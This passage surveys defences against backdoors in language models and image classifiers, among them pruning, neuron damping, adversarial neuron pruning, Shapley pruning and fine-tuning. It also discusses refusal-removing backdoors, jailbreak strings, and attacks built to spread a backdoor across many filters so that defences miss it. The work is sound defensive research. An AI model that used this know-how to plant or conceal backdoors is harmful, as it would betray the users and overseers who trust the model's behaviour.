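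Some signs of a trigger are visible in a single attention head, while others appear only when heads are compared. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) looks for heads in which most tokens attend most strongly to the same token, and examines how that focus drifts in backdoored models. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* reports that triggers make the heads unusually similar to one another, which a score computed from one head at a time could not detect. Both findings describe how heads respond and do not establish whether the heads cause the backdoor.

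### Pruning a backdoor before pruning the model's abilities

If a backdoor occupies fewer parts of a model than the model's general abilities do, heavy pruning should destroy the backdoor first. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToxScreen* on a large set of backdoored language models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. They removed attention heads, whole MLP layers or individual weights, and measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 0.25.

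The results depended on what the backdoor did. In one group, the trigger stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Removing half of the heads lowered average ASR from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the MLP layers lowered it to 7%. MMLU scores fell from about 0.58 to between 0.43 and 0.45. In another group, the trigger made the model's answers strongly negative in tone. The same kinds of pruning lowered ASR from 46% to about 26%, and MMLU scores fell to about 0.44. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the refusal backdoors are sparser than general ability, and that the sentiment backdoors are at least as distributed as general ability.

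The gap between the decline in the backdoors and the decline in general ability is narrower than it appears from the raw scores. An MMLU score of 0.44 is about 75% of the original, but guessing alone would achieve 43% of the original. Measured from the guessing level, the pruned models lost about 40 to 45% of their ability. ASR fell by 52% and 67% for the refusal backdoors and by 43% for the sentiment backdoors. The refusal backdoors therefore declined somewhat faster than general ability, and the sentiment backdoors declined at about the same rate.

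Part of the faster decline may also reflect the damaged model's lost competence rather than a difference in how many parts the backdoor uses. A harmful request counts as a success only if the model writes an answer that carries it out, which takes much more competence than writing in a negative tone. The average of 21% also includes many models in which the refusal backdoor barely worked to begin with.

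At 90% pruning, the attack success rate for the sentiment backdoors rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU scores fell to chance. Hughes and colleagues describe the backdoor as persisting and sometimes growing stronger, but another language model scored the tone and may have rated broken text as negative. Running the same pruned models without the trigger would show whether the trigger still had any effect.

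### Damping a small share of the neurons

Pruning half of a model is a blunt test. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, instead select about 0.1% of the MLP neurons. Their method, DeCNIP, is for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, and it doesn't need the real trigger:

1. The defender searches for a short string of tokens that makes the model respond to harmful requests as it does to harmless ones.
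2. She records each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with this string, $A_{\text{trig}}$, and on harmful and harmless requests without it, $A_{\text{normal}}$.
3. She marks a neuron as critical if its activation rises enough in both absolute and relative terms. For some weight matrices, she also marks neurons whose activation changes sign by a large enough amount.
4. She multiplies the weights of all the marked neurons by a small factor, given as 0.01 in one part of the paper and 0.1 in another.

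For two positive activations, the condition in the third step is

$$A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{normal}}>\eta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{normal}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}>\lambda$$

where the defender sets $\eta$ and $\lambda$ for each model.

Across five models and four attacks, DeCNIP lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 65.18% to 2.90%, and to 2.52% in the results for the original triggers. The best of the seven other defences, a form of fine-tuning, left ASR at 22.61%. Models repaired with DeCNIP kept 97% of their performance on ordinary benchmarks on average. On a model with 70 billion parameters, DeCNIP lowered average ASR from 56.53% to 7.33%.

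These backdoors therefore depend on a small part of the model, in contrast to the attention-head results. But "critical" here describes how a neuron responds, much as TAC does, and the defender damps all the critical neurons together. Llama-2-7B has about 350,000 MLP neurons, so 0.1% would be roughly 350. One of these might carry the whole backdoor, or each might contribute a little. Restoring the damped neurons in stages, with the real trigger present, would help distinguish these possibilities.

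It is also unclear how specific these neurons are to the backdoor. The strings that DeCNIP finds bear little or no relation to the planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues found that similar searches never recovered a planted trigger and instead produced general-purpose jailbreaks, strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. DeCNIP may therefore damp neurons that a model uses whenever it complies with a harmful request. Damping them would also stop the backdoor, but it wouldn't locate the part of the model that recognises the trigger.

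An attacker who edits weights directly can concentrate a backdoor much further. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues placed a backdoor in seven neurons of a language model's last MLP layer, and it worked on at least 98.8% of triggered tests. This concentration also helps defenders, since automated checks that had no clean copy for comparison flagged 91.4% of altered models, with a 9.7% false alarm rate.

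### Finding the direction without the trigger

Li, Han and colleagues also saw signs of a shared shift in the hidden states. In the first layer of a backdoored Llama-2, harmful requests had similar hidden states with and without the trigger. By the last layers, harmful requests with the trigger were closer to harmless requests than to the same requests without it. We would expect this if the trigger moved many different prompts in a similar direction, but similarity alone doesn't show that the movement causes the harmful answers.

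Hughes and colleagues tried to recover backdoors using the hidden-state direction for the behaviour a defender fears. This failed because that direction often didn't match the backdoor's. For example, researchers can find a direction that tracks refusal, but a backdoor that stops refusals may act along a different one.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt* (2026), met the same obstacle when they tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by pushing the hidden state along a direction. They built one direction from six general questions that earlier work had used to detect hidden behaviour, and it did no better than random directions. A direction they built from the trigger did better. Yu, Zhou and colleagues also used the trigger, and the two sets of results together suggest that many of these backdoors have a useful direction, but that a defender can't easily find it from the model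 alone.

Hughes and colleagues had more success with a measure that doesn't require choosing a unit at all. Let $B$ be the strength of the refusal signal in the hidden state, $\theta$ the weights of the last few layers and $x$ the input. They calculate

$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

and take the spectral norm of $M$, the measure that CLP computes from a filter's weights. Like the cross terms in classical pruning, $M$ describes how two influences depend on each other, but here they are the input and the weights instead of two weights. Planted triggers reduced this norm more than most jailbreak strings did. Keeping only the strings that reduced it by at least 20% removed most of the false candidates and retained nearly all the real triggers. The measure helps to decide whether a suspicious string is a planted trigger, but it doesn't identify neurons to prune.

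### Can a backdoor hide among neurons with clear jobs?

Several researchers argued in 2026 that individual neurons are much easier to understand than the field had assumed. The earlier view was that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so researchers must first train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features.

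In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimates that roughly 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B, a large open language model, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how far one looks into weak activations. In the image classifier InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after Cammarata changed the architecture. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presents neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely.

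This supports inspecting a network one filter at a time, but a backdoor could still be spread across many filters. Every filter in the hundred-filter example could have a single clear job. The trigger would make a filter that detects wheels slightly more active, by an amount that ordinary pictures also produce. The images that activate the filter most would all show wheels, so "detects wheels" would be a correct description even though it doesn't mention the trigger. A backdoor built to be spread out would show up in weak activations, where Cammarata's percentages are least certain.

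In language models, recalling a fact can depend on many neurons that are each interpretable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented related concepts. A backdoor, like a fact, links a cue to a response, so it could also depend on many neurons that are each interpretable.

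The estimates also come from networks that nobody trained to mislead an analyst. Grond's training suppresses filters with unusually strong weights, and an attacker could similarly penalise any neuron whose description revealed the backdoor. Even without such an attack, a model with a million neurons has two million positive and negative halves, and the 2 to 4% that remain unexplained would number 40,000 to 80,000.

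A backdoor may be able to spread across more neurons in a larger model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. These models had no planted backdoors, so the result shows only that larger models ordinarily use more neurons at once.

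Readable neurons are most useful to a defender who can compare them with an earlier version of the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in fine-tuned models, some of them deliberately backdoored, with the same neuron before fine-tuning. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. The neurons largely kept their earlier functions, so in such a model a defender should look for familiar neurons that have become active in the wrong context, as well as a new neuron devoted to the trigger. Someone who downloads a backdoored model without its original cannot make this comparison.

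## How can a defence act on filters jointly?

A defender who suspects that several filters act together could test them in groups, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly with group size. A layer of 512 filters has 130,816 pairs and 22,238,720 triples. If one test took a hundredth of a second, testing every pair would take about 22 minutes, every triple about two and a half days, and every group of five about 91 years. Backdoor filters can also sit in different layers. A ResNet-18 has about 4,800 filters, and testing every triple would take nearly six years. Even then, groups of two or three would be too small to reveal the six-of-ten backdoor described earlier.

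Some defences avoid this problem by adjusting all filters at once, or by sampling groups at random, before they prune. Others retrain the network or add a layer to it, without selecting filters, so that the backdoor's combined effect no longer changes the prediction.

### Perturbing every filter at once

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) disturbs the network's weights instead of its input. Wu and Wang, in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, multiply each filter's weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, where $\delta$ and $\xi$ lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. With $h$ for the outputs of the previous layer, the filter then computes

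$$\max\big(0,\;(1+\delta)\,w\cdot h+(1+\xi)\,b\big)$$

A defence can choose the multipliers of all filters together to maximise the loss on clean images. One backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss with respect to every multiplier, so this takes far less computation than testing groups of filters.

Wu and Wang tried it on a clean ResNet-18 and two backdoored ones. At the same $\varepsilon$, the backdoored networks misclassified more images, most of them as the target label, although no image carried a trigger.

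The earlier example of a backdoor spread over a hundred filters shows why it helps to shift all their activations together. That network gives the target label when a weighted sum of the filters' activations passes 5, and each filter has a weight of 0.1. Reaching that threshold through a single filter means raising its activation by 50 standard deviations, whereas raising all hundred together takes only half a standard deviation each.

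However, if $\varepsilon$ is below 1, both terms in the formula keep their signs, so a silent filter whose weighted input and bias are both negative stays at zero unless changes in earlier layers alter its input.

To repair the network, ANP gives each of the $n$ filters a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

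Here $L$ is the loss on clean images, and $\odot$ multiplies each filter's weights or bias by its own number. The first term keeps the masked network accurate. The second keeps it accurate under the worst perturbation. Wu and Wang set $\alpha$ to 0.2, which gives the second term four fifths of the weight, and $\varepsilon$ to 0.4. The procedure is as follows:

1. The defender sets every mask to 1.
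2. For a batch of clean images, she draws random perturbations, moves each one by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss, and cuts off anything outside the permitted range.
3. She adjusts all the masks slightly to reduce the weighted sum of the two terms.
4. She repeats steps 2 and 3 for 2,000 batches.
5. She prunes every filter whose mask is below 0.2 and restores all the others to full strength.

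In networks with batch normalisation, she perturbs that step's scale and shift instead, because normalisation could cancel a change to the weights.

The perturbation is only partly joint. In step 2, each filter moves according to its own slope at the random starting point, as if the other filters stood still. But the loss in step 3 comes from a network in which all of them have moved, so each mask reflects how its filter behaves while the others are disturbed. Taking several smaller looks at the slopes in step 2 would capture more of the interactions. Wu and Wang varied the number of steps for an attack that blends a faint pattern into the image:

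| Steps per perturbation | Filters pruned, ε = 0.1 | ASR | Filters pruned, ε = 0.4 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 65.2% | 233 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 188 | 13.4% | 239 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 235 | 1.1% | 281 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 259 | 0.9% | 296 | 31.3% |

With the small $\varepsilon$, more steps helped. With the large $\varepsilon$, ten steps removed 63 more filters than one step and still left an ASR of 31%. Wu and Wang's explanation is that a strong perturbation makes too many filters sensitive for the method to identify those carrying the backdoor. A more thorough joint search can therefore rank the filters less accurately.

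### Why ANP still ends with one decision per filter

The final step compares each mask separately with a threshold of 0.2, which can undo the masks' joint effect. In the earlier additive backdoor, ten filters each add one point to the target label's score, and the correct class leads by 5.5. If all ten masks settle at 0.5, the filters add only 5 points and the backdoor stops working. But 0.5 is above the threshold, so the defender restores all ten filters and the backdoor returns. Five masks at 0 and five at 1 would also give 5 points, and would still block the backdoor after the final step. The objective does not penalise masks between 0 and 1.

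This did not happen in the BadNets network that Wu and Wang examined, where a distinct group of masks fell to zero. Thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 worked for all four network designs they tried. The danger is greater when many filters contribute equally, because filters with similar slopes will tend to get similar masks. The threshold would then keep them all or delete them all, and deleting them would also remove anything they contribute to the network's normal predictions.

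With 500 clean images, ANP reduced average ASR across six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.6% to 1.2%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average and by 3.5 for BadNets. When Wu and Wang left out the perturbation, ASR stayed high while they fitted the masks, and no mask came close to zero.

The result also depended on which layer was pruned. In a small digit-recognition network, pruning two filters in the second convolutional layer reduced ASR to 0.43%. Pruning 150 neurons in the next layer, which is fully connected, left ASR at 4.42% and lowered clean accuracy to 92.5%. The backdoor may have passed through a couple of filters and then spread to many neurons, although the ranking may also have been poorer in the later layer.

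Other teams have had less success with ANP. Iwahana and colleagues, who used a slightly smaller $\varepsilon$, measured an average ASR of 49.3% across six attacks on CIFAR-10, with three still above 90%. Wu and Wang did not test ANP against any attack designed to spread the backdoor across many filters. Grond, which is designed to do this, largely withstood ANP in its designers' tests.

### Sampling groups of filters

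Shapley pruning, the method in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, estimates each filter's average effect on the attack success rate (ASR) across many sets of already-deleted filters. Measuring ASR requires a trigger, so the defender first reconstructs one and identifies the target label, much as in *Neural Cleanse*. She then deletes the network's filters one at a time in random order and records how much each deletion lowers the reconstructed trigger's ASR. She does this for 50 orders, prunes the filters with the largest average drops, and fine-tunes the network.

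Averaging over random orders gives credit to redundant filters that a removal test would miss, but it takes many measurements, so the defender uses two shortcuts to save time. She abandons an order once ASR has fallen below a limit such as 20%, and the filters she hasn't reached get no score from that order. After the first 30 orders, she tends to put the highest-scoring filters near the front, to measure them more often. These shortcuts work well when a few filters matter a lot. In one test, 46 of the method's 50 highest-ranked filters were among the top 70 in an estimate from 5,000 orders.

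But the early stop could hide redundant filters. The paper reports that ASR drops sharply after a small portion of the neurons is removed. Suppose a backdoor needs any six of ten filters in a layer of 512. Random deletion breaks it by removing the fifth of those ten, which takes about 233 deletions on average. By then, general damage to the network may already have pushed ASR below the limit, and none of the ten would get credit.

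Sampling Shapley values can also miss most of a backdoor's filters when they all make equally small contributions. If a hundred interchangeable filters share a backdoor, each has a Shapley value of only about 0.01. Suppose the backdoor works fully as long as 51 of them remain. Even if the defender runs every order to the end, only one filter gets credit in each, so 50 random orders would identify about 40 different filters. The other 60 would tie with harmless filters at zero. Deleting the 40 would leave the backdoor fully working, because 60 of its filters would remain. Moving the credited filters to the front of later orders makes the rest even harder to find.

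In its published tests, Shapley pruning used one clean image per class and left ASR below 1% in all ten cases. Clean accuracy usually fell by less than a percentage point, and the largest loss was 2.9 points. On CIFAR-10, it reduced ASR from 99.6% to 0.06% using ten images, while clean accuracy fell from 86.1% to 85.6%. *Fine-Pruning* with the same ten images left the network only 35% accurate. Shapley pruning removed about 1% of the neurons, compared with about 25% for *Fine-Pruning*.

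Using a reconstructed trigger instead of the real one made little difference in these tests. The reconstructions differed from the real triggers in shape and colour, but using the real trigger improved clean accuracy by at most 1.3 points and changed ASR by less than 0.7 points. The method also worked without clean images, using artificial ones built from the statistics stored in the network's batch normalisation. ASR was again below 1%, though accuracy fell by up to 3.5 points. Two of the five kinds of attack used a different trigger for each image, but none deliberately spread the backdoor over many filters, so the case of equal small values remains untested.

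### Subtracting a pattern instead of deleting filters

A pruning mask can only turn a filter down. It can't remove a pattern that many filters share while leaving the rest of their activity alone. Zhu, Wei and colleagues, in *Neural Polarizer*, do this by inserting one extra layer near the end of the network and leaving every original weight unchanged. If $a_i$ is the output of filter $i$ at some position, the new layer computes

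$$a'_j=\sum_i \theta_{ji}\,a_i$$

followed by batch normalisation. In the hundred-filter example, a weight of 0.99 on each filter's own output and −0.01 on each of the others would subtract the average and remove the backdoor's shift. Pruning would have to turn down most of the hundred filters to get the same result.

The defender doesn't know which pattern to subtract, so she has to imitate the trigger. For each clean image, she takes the most likely wrong class as her guess for the target label and searches for a small change to the image that pushes the network towards that class. She then trains the new layer so that the network classifies both the changed image and the original correctly. She repeats the search as the layer improves.

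On CIFAR-10, with 2,500 clean images, this reduced average ASR across eight attacks from 95.2% to 1.6%, and clean accuracy from 93.0% to 90.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, ASR fell from 89.9% to 2.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 56.5% to 50.5%. In the same tests, ANP left average ASRs of 23.0% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on Tiny ImageNet.

The repair by Zhu and colleagues was less effective against an attack with a smooth, hard-to-see trigger when it didn't use a guess about the target label. ASR after the repair was 17.2% when they searched for image changes that caused any error, compared with 0.2% when they searched for changes that led to the guessed label. They also tested an attacker who knows the defence and trains the backdoored network to resist small image changes. ASR after the repair was between 3.9% and 5.2% for four attacks.

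That precaution differs from spreading the backdoor over filters, which none of the attacks in the main experiments is designed to do. Even spreading alone shouldn't be a problem for a layer that can subtract any direction. A backdoor that uses the same direction as the target class's ordinary features would be harder to remove, because subtracting that direction would also make the network worse at recognising that class.

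### Retraining every weight

FT-SAM, the most effective defence overall in the Grond tests, doesn't look for a culprit in any form. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the loss at the network's current weights. FT-SAM uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the worst loss that any small change to the weights could cause:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|\eta\|\le\rho}\;L(w+\eta)$$

This has the same form as ANP's objective, but the solution is a new set of weights, so the defence doesn't need to rank filters correctly or choose a threshold. It also doesn't need to guess anything about the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues found that it reduced average ASR on CIFAR-10 to 2.0%, with a 0.9-point drop in clean accuracy. On German traffic signs, though, average ASR was still 34.1%, and ASR for the BadNets backdoor was 100%. Grond also remained largely effective against FT-SAM on CIFAR-10.

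Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, retrain the network while disturbing it in the way ANP does. (Four of the paper's five authors later designed Grond.) They first use the disturbance to detect a backdoor. It gave unstable results from one random start to the next, so they also divide the features $g(x)$, the outputs of the last layer before classification, with a mask $m$:

$$\min_m\; L\big(g(x)\odot m\big)-L\big(g(x)\odot(1-m)\big)+\lambda\,|m|$$

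The part of the feature maps that the mask $m$ keeps should be enough to classify clean images correctly, and the remaining part should classify them badly. The defender then disturbs all the neurons and classifies clean images using only the remaining part. If most of the predictions fall in one class, she treats the network as backdoored. The mask has 8,192 entries, one for each position in 512 feature maps, so it isn't limited to whole filters.

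With 1% of the training data, BAN classified 97.2% of networks correctly across five attacks and three network designs, and raised no false alarms on 60 clean networks. The last term in the formula, which penalises the mask's size, is important. Without it, the mask can keep everything. BTI-DBF, an earlier method with a similar mask but no such penalty, detected only 5 of 20 BadNets networks and none of 20 with a blended trigger. Adding the penalty to BTI-DBF raised the counts to 18 and 20.

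To repair a network, the defender fine-tunes it to classify clean images correctly both with and without the disturbance. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data, this reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.3% to 2.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. Plain fine-tuning with the same settings left ASR at 38.8%.

On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, plain fine-tuning alone reduced ASR to below 1% for each of three attacks, so adding the disturbance could reduce it little further. Adding the disturbance did preserve accuracy somewhat better, with losses of 4.5 to 7.1 points compared with 6.8 to 10.3 for plain fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues also report that BAN detected two attacks designed to make triggered images produce activations like those of clean images, though neither attack was designed to spread the backdoor over filters.

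### Calculating the shift that a trigger would cause

In November 2025, Iwahana and colleagues replaced the search for a trigger with a problem that has an exact solution. They work in the last layer before the class scores, where the filters' contributions simply add up. For each class $k$, they calculate the smallest vector $s_k$ that would move every clean image into that class:

$$\min_{s_k}\;\tfrac12\|s_k\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot(s_k+\hat{x}_i)\ge 0\;\text{ for every image } i \text{ and every class } j\ne k$$

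Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the layer's output for clean image $i$, and $w_j$ holds the weights from the layer to class $j$. Constant terms are left out. With 2,500 images and nine other classes, there are 22,500 conditions. But for each class only the image that is hardest to move matters, so nine conditions are enough.

The vector's length doesn't depend on how evenly the filters share the shift, so spreading a backdoor across many filters doesn't make it smaller by this measure. For example, moving one filter by 10 units and moving a hundred filters by 1 unit each both give a length of 10. But the calculation uses only clean images and the final weights, so it finds the smallest shift that would produce the target label, which may not be the shift that the real trigger causes.

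The defender treats a class with an unusually short vector as the target label. She then fine-tunes the network so that clean images keep their correct labels even when she adds this vector to their activations. The method was designed to reconstruct the trigger-activated change (TAC). Iwahana and colleagues found that fine-tuning with the vector worked better than using it to choose filters to prune.

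They tested it with 5% of the training data:

| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | ASR after, with a random class's vector | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy lost with a random class's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 2.4% | 4.7% | 1.5 points | 3.1 points |
| German traffic signs | 99.0% | 2.4% | 4.2% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.8% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 3.3 points | 8.4 points |

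The comparison with random classes suggests that much of the benefit doesn't come from identifying the right shift. Iwahana and colleagues point out that a random choice at each training step sometimes picks the true target label. That is a reasonable explanation for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but on Tiny ImageNet a random choice would pick the target only once in 200 steps on average. Training the network to tolerate shifts in general seems to weaken the backdoor, and knowing the target label mainly preserves accuracy on clean inputs.

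The main experiments use six standard attacks, none of which is designed to spread the backdoor across filters. A test against Grond would be especially informative, because its TAC values are even across filters in this same layer.

### Testing a group and its complement

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, returned to pruning in September 2025 with a method that evaluates whole groups of filters. Each filter has two learned numbers between 0 and 1, $a$ and $s$, which determine its place in a mask $a'$ and in an inverse mask $\bar a'$:

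$$a'=\sigma\big(k(a-0.5)\big)+s\,\sigma\big(k(0.5-a)\big),\qquad \bar a'=\sigma\big(k(0.5-a)\big)+s\,\sigma\big(k(a-0.5)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $k=20$ makes the rise steep. Both masks keep the filter if $s$ is near 1, and exactly one does if $s$ is near 0. Most filters end up in the shared group, so the two masked networks differ in only a small share of their filters.

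The defender first fits the masks so that the masked network classifies clean images as the original does, while the inverse-masked network gets them wrong. She then searches for a change to each clean image that makes the original and the inverse-masked network give the same wrong answer. Because the inverse-masked network lacks filters that the ordinary task needs, the change has to act through the remaining filters. She then adjusts both masks so that the masked network classifies the changed images as it did the clean ones, while the inverse-masked network still gets them wrong, and repeats the search with the new masks.

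This resembles a stimulation test and a removal test on a whole group, with a guessed trigger instead of the real one. The suspected filters must cause the error when they are kept, and the error must disappear when they are removed. The first condition is easier to meet than in the intact network because some of the evidence for the correct class is missing, as in the earlier *Neural Cleanse* experiment that silenced most of a layer.

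Dunnett and colleagues tested the method on 288 backdoored networks, covering eight attacks, four network designs, three datasets and three poisoning rates. The table gives the median ASR and the median share of clean accuracy lost for different numbers of clean images per class.

| Defence | ASR, 2 images | Accuracy lost | ASR, 10 images | Accuracy lost | ASR, 100 images | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
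| *Fine-Pruning* | 29.5% | 3.2% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 12.4% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 51.4% | 0.0% | 25.2% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Invertible masks | 5.6% | 17.3% | 4.7% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| FT-SAM | 4.6% | 19.0% | 4.8% | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Invertible masks removed backdoors much more reliably than ANP, but the extra accuracy loss in these medians is larger than the marginal loss that Dunnett and colleagues describe. With two images per class, both methods that brought ASR below 6% lost more than a sixth of the network's accuracy. With a hundred, FT-SAM had the lower ASR and lost no accuracy. The masks' advantage with little data is that the network classifies more triggered images correctly, which a low ASR doesn't guarantee. ANP left a high ASR but lost no accuracy, which suggests that it often pruned too little, as it would if its threshold restored filters with intermediate masks.

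The new method is also sensitive to its settings. In one traffic-sign network with a different trigger for each image, raising the penalty on pruning from 10 to 15 increased ASR after the repair from 1.1% to 52.1%. The result also depended on the quality of the guessed trigger. ASR after the repair was lower when the network assigned more of the images changed by that trigger to the real target label. None of the eight attacks was designed to spread the backdoor over many filters, so it is unknown whether the search would find the right group of filters for such an attack.

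### Backdoors that are only just switched off

A repaired network can have a low ASR and still contain most of the backdoor. In the additive example, after five of the ten filters are deleted, the trigger still adds 5 points to the target label, but the correct label leads by 5.5. The trigger no longer works alone, but an attacker who can gain another half point by adjusting the image will get the target label again.

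Dunnett and colleagues tested this kind of reactivation on traffic-sign networks repaired with a hundred clean images per class. The attacker could query the repaired network without limit and adjusted each triggered image separately. Averaged over ten combinations of attack and network design, ASR rose to about 60% in networks repaired with invertible masks and 61% in those repaired with FT-SAM. It reached about 40% after SAU, another form of fine-tuning, which trains the network on image changes that fool both the original and the repaired version.

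An attacker can often find small changes that fool even a clean network, so part of this success may be unrelated to a surviving backdoor. Running the same attack on networks that never had a backdoor would show how much of the success is due to filters the defence left behind.
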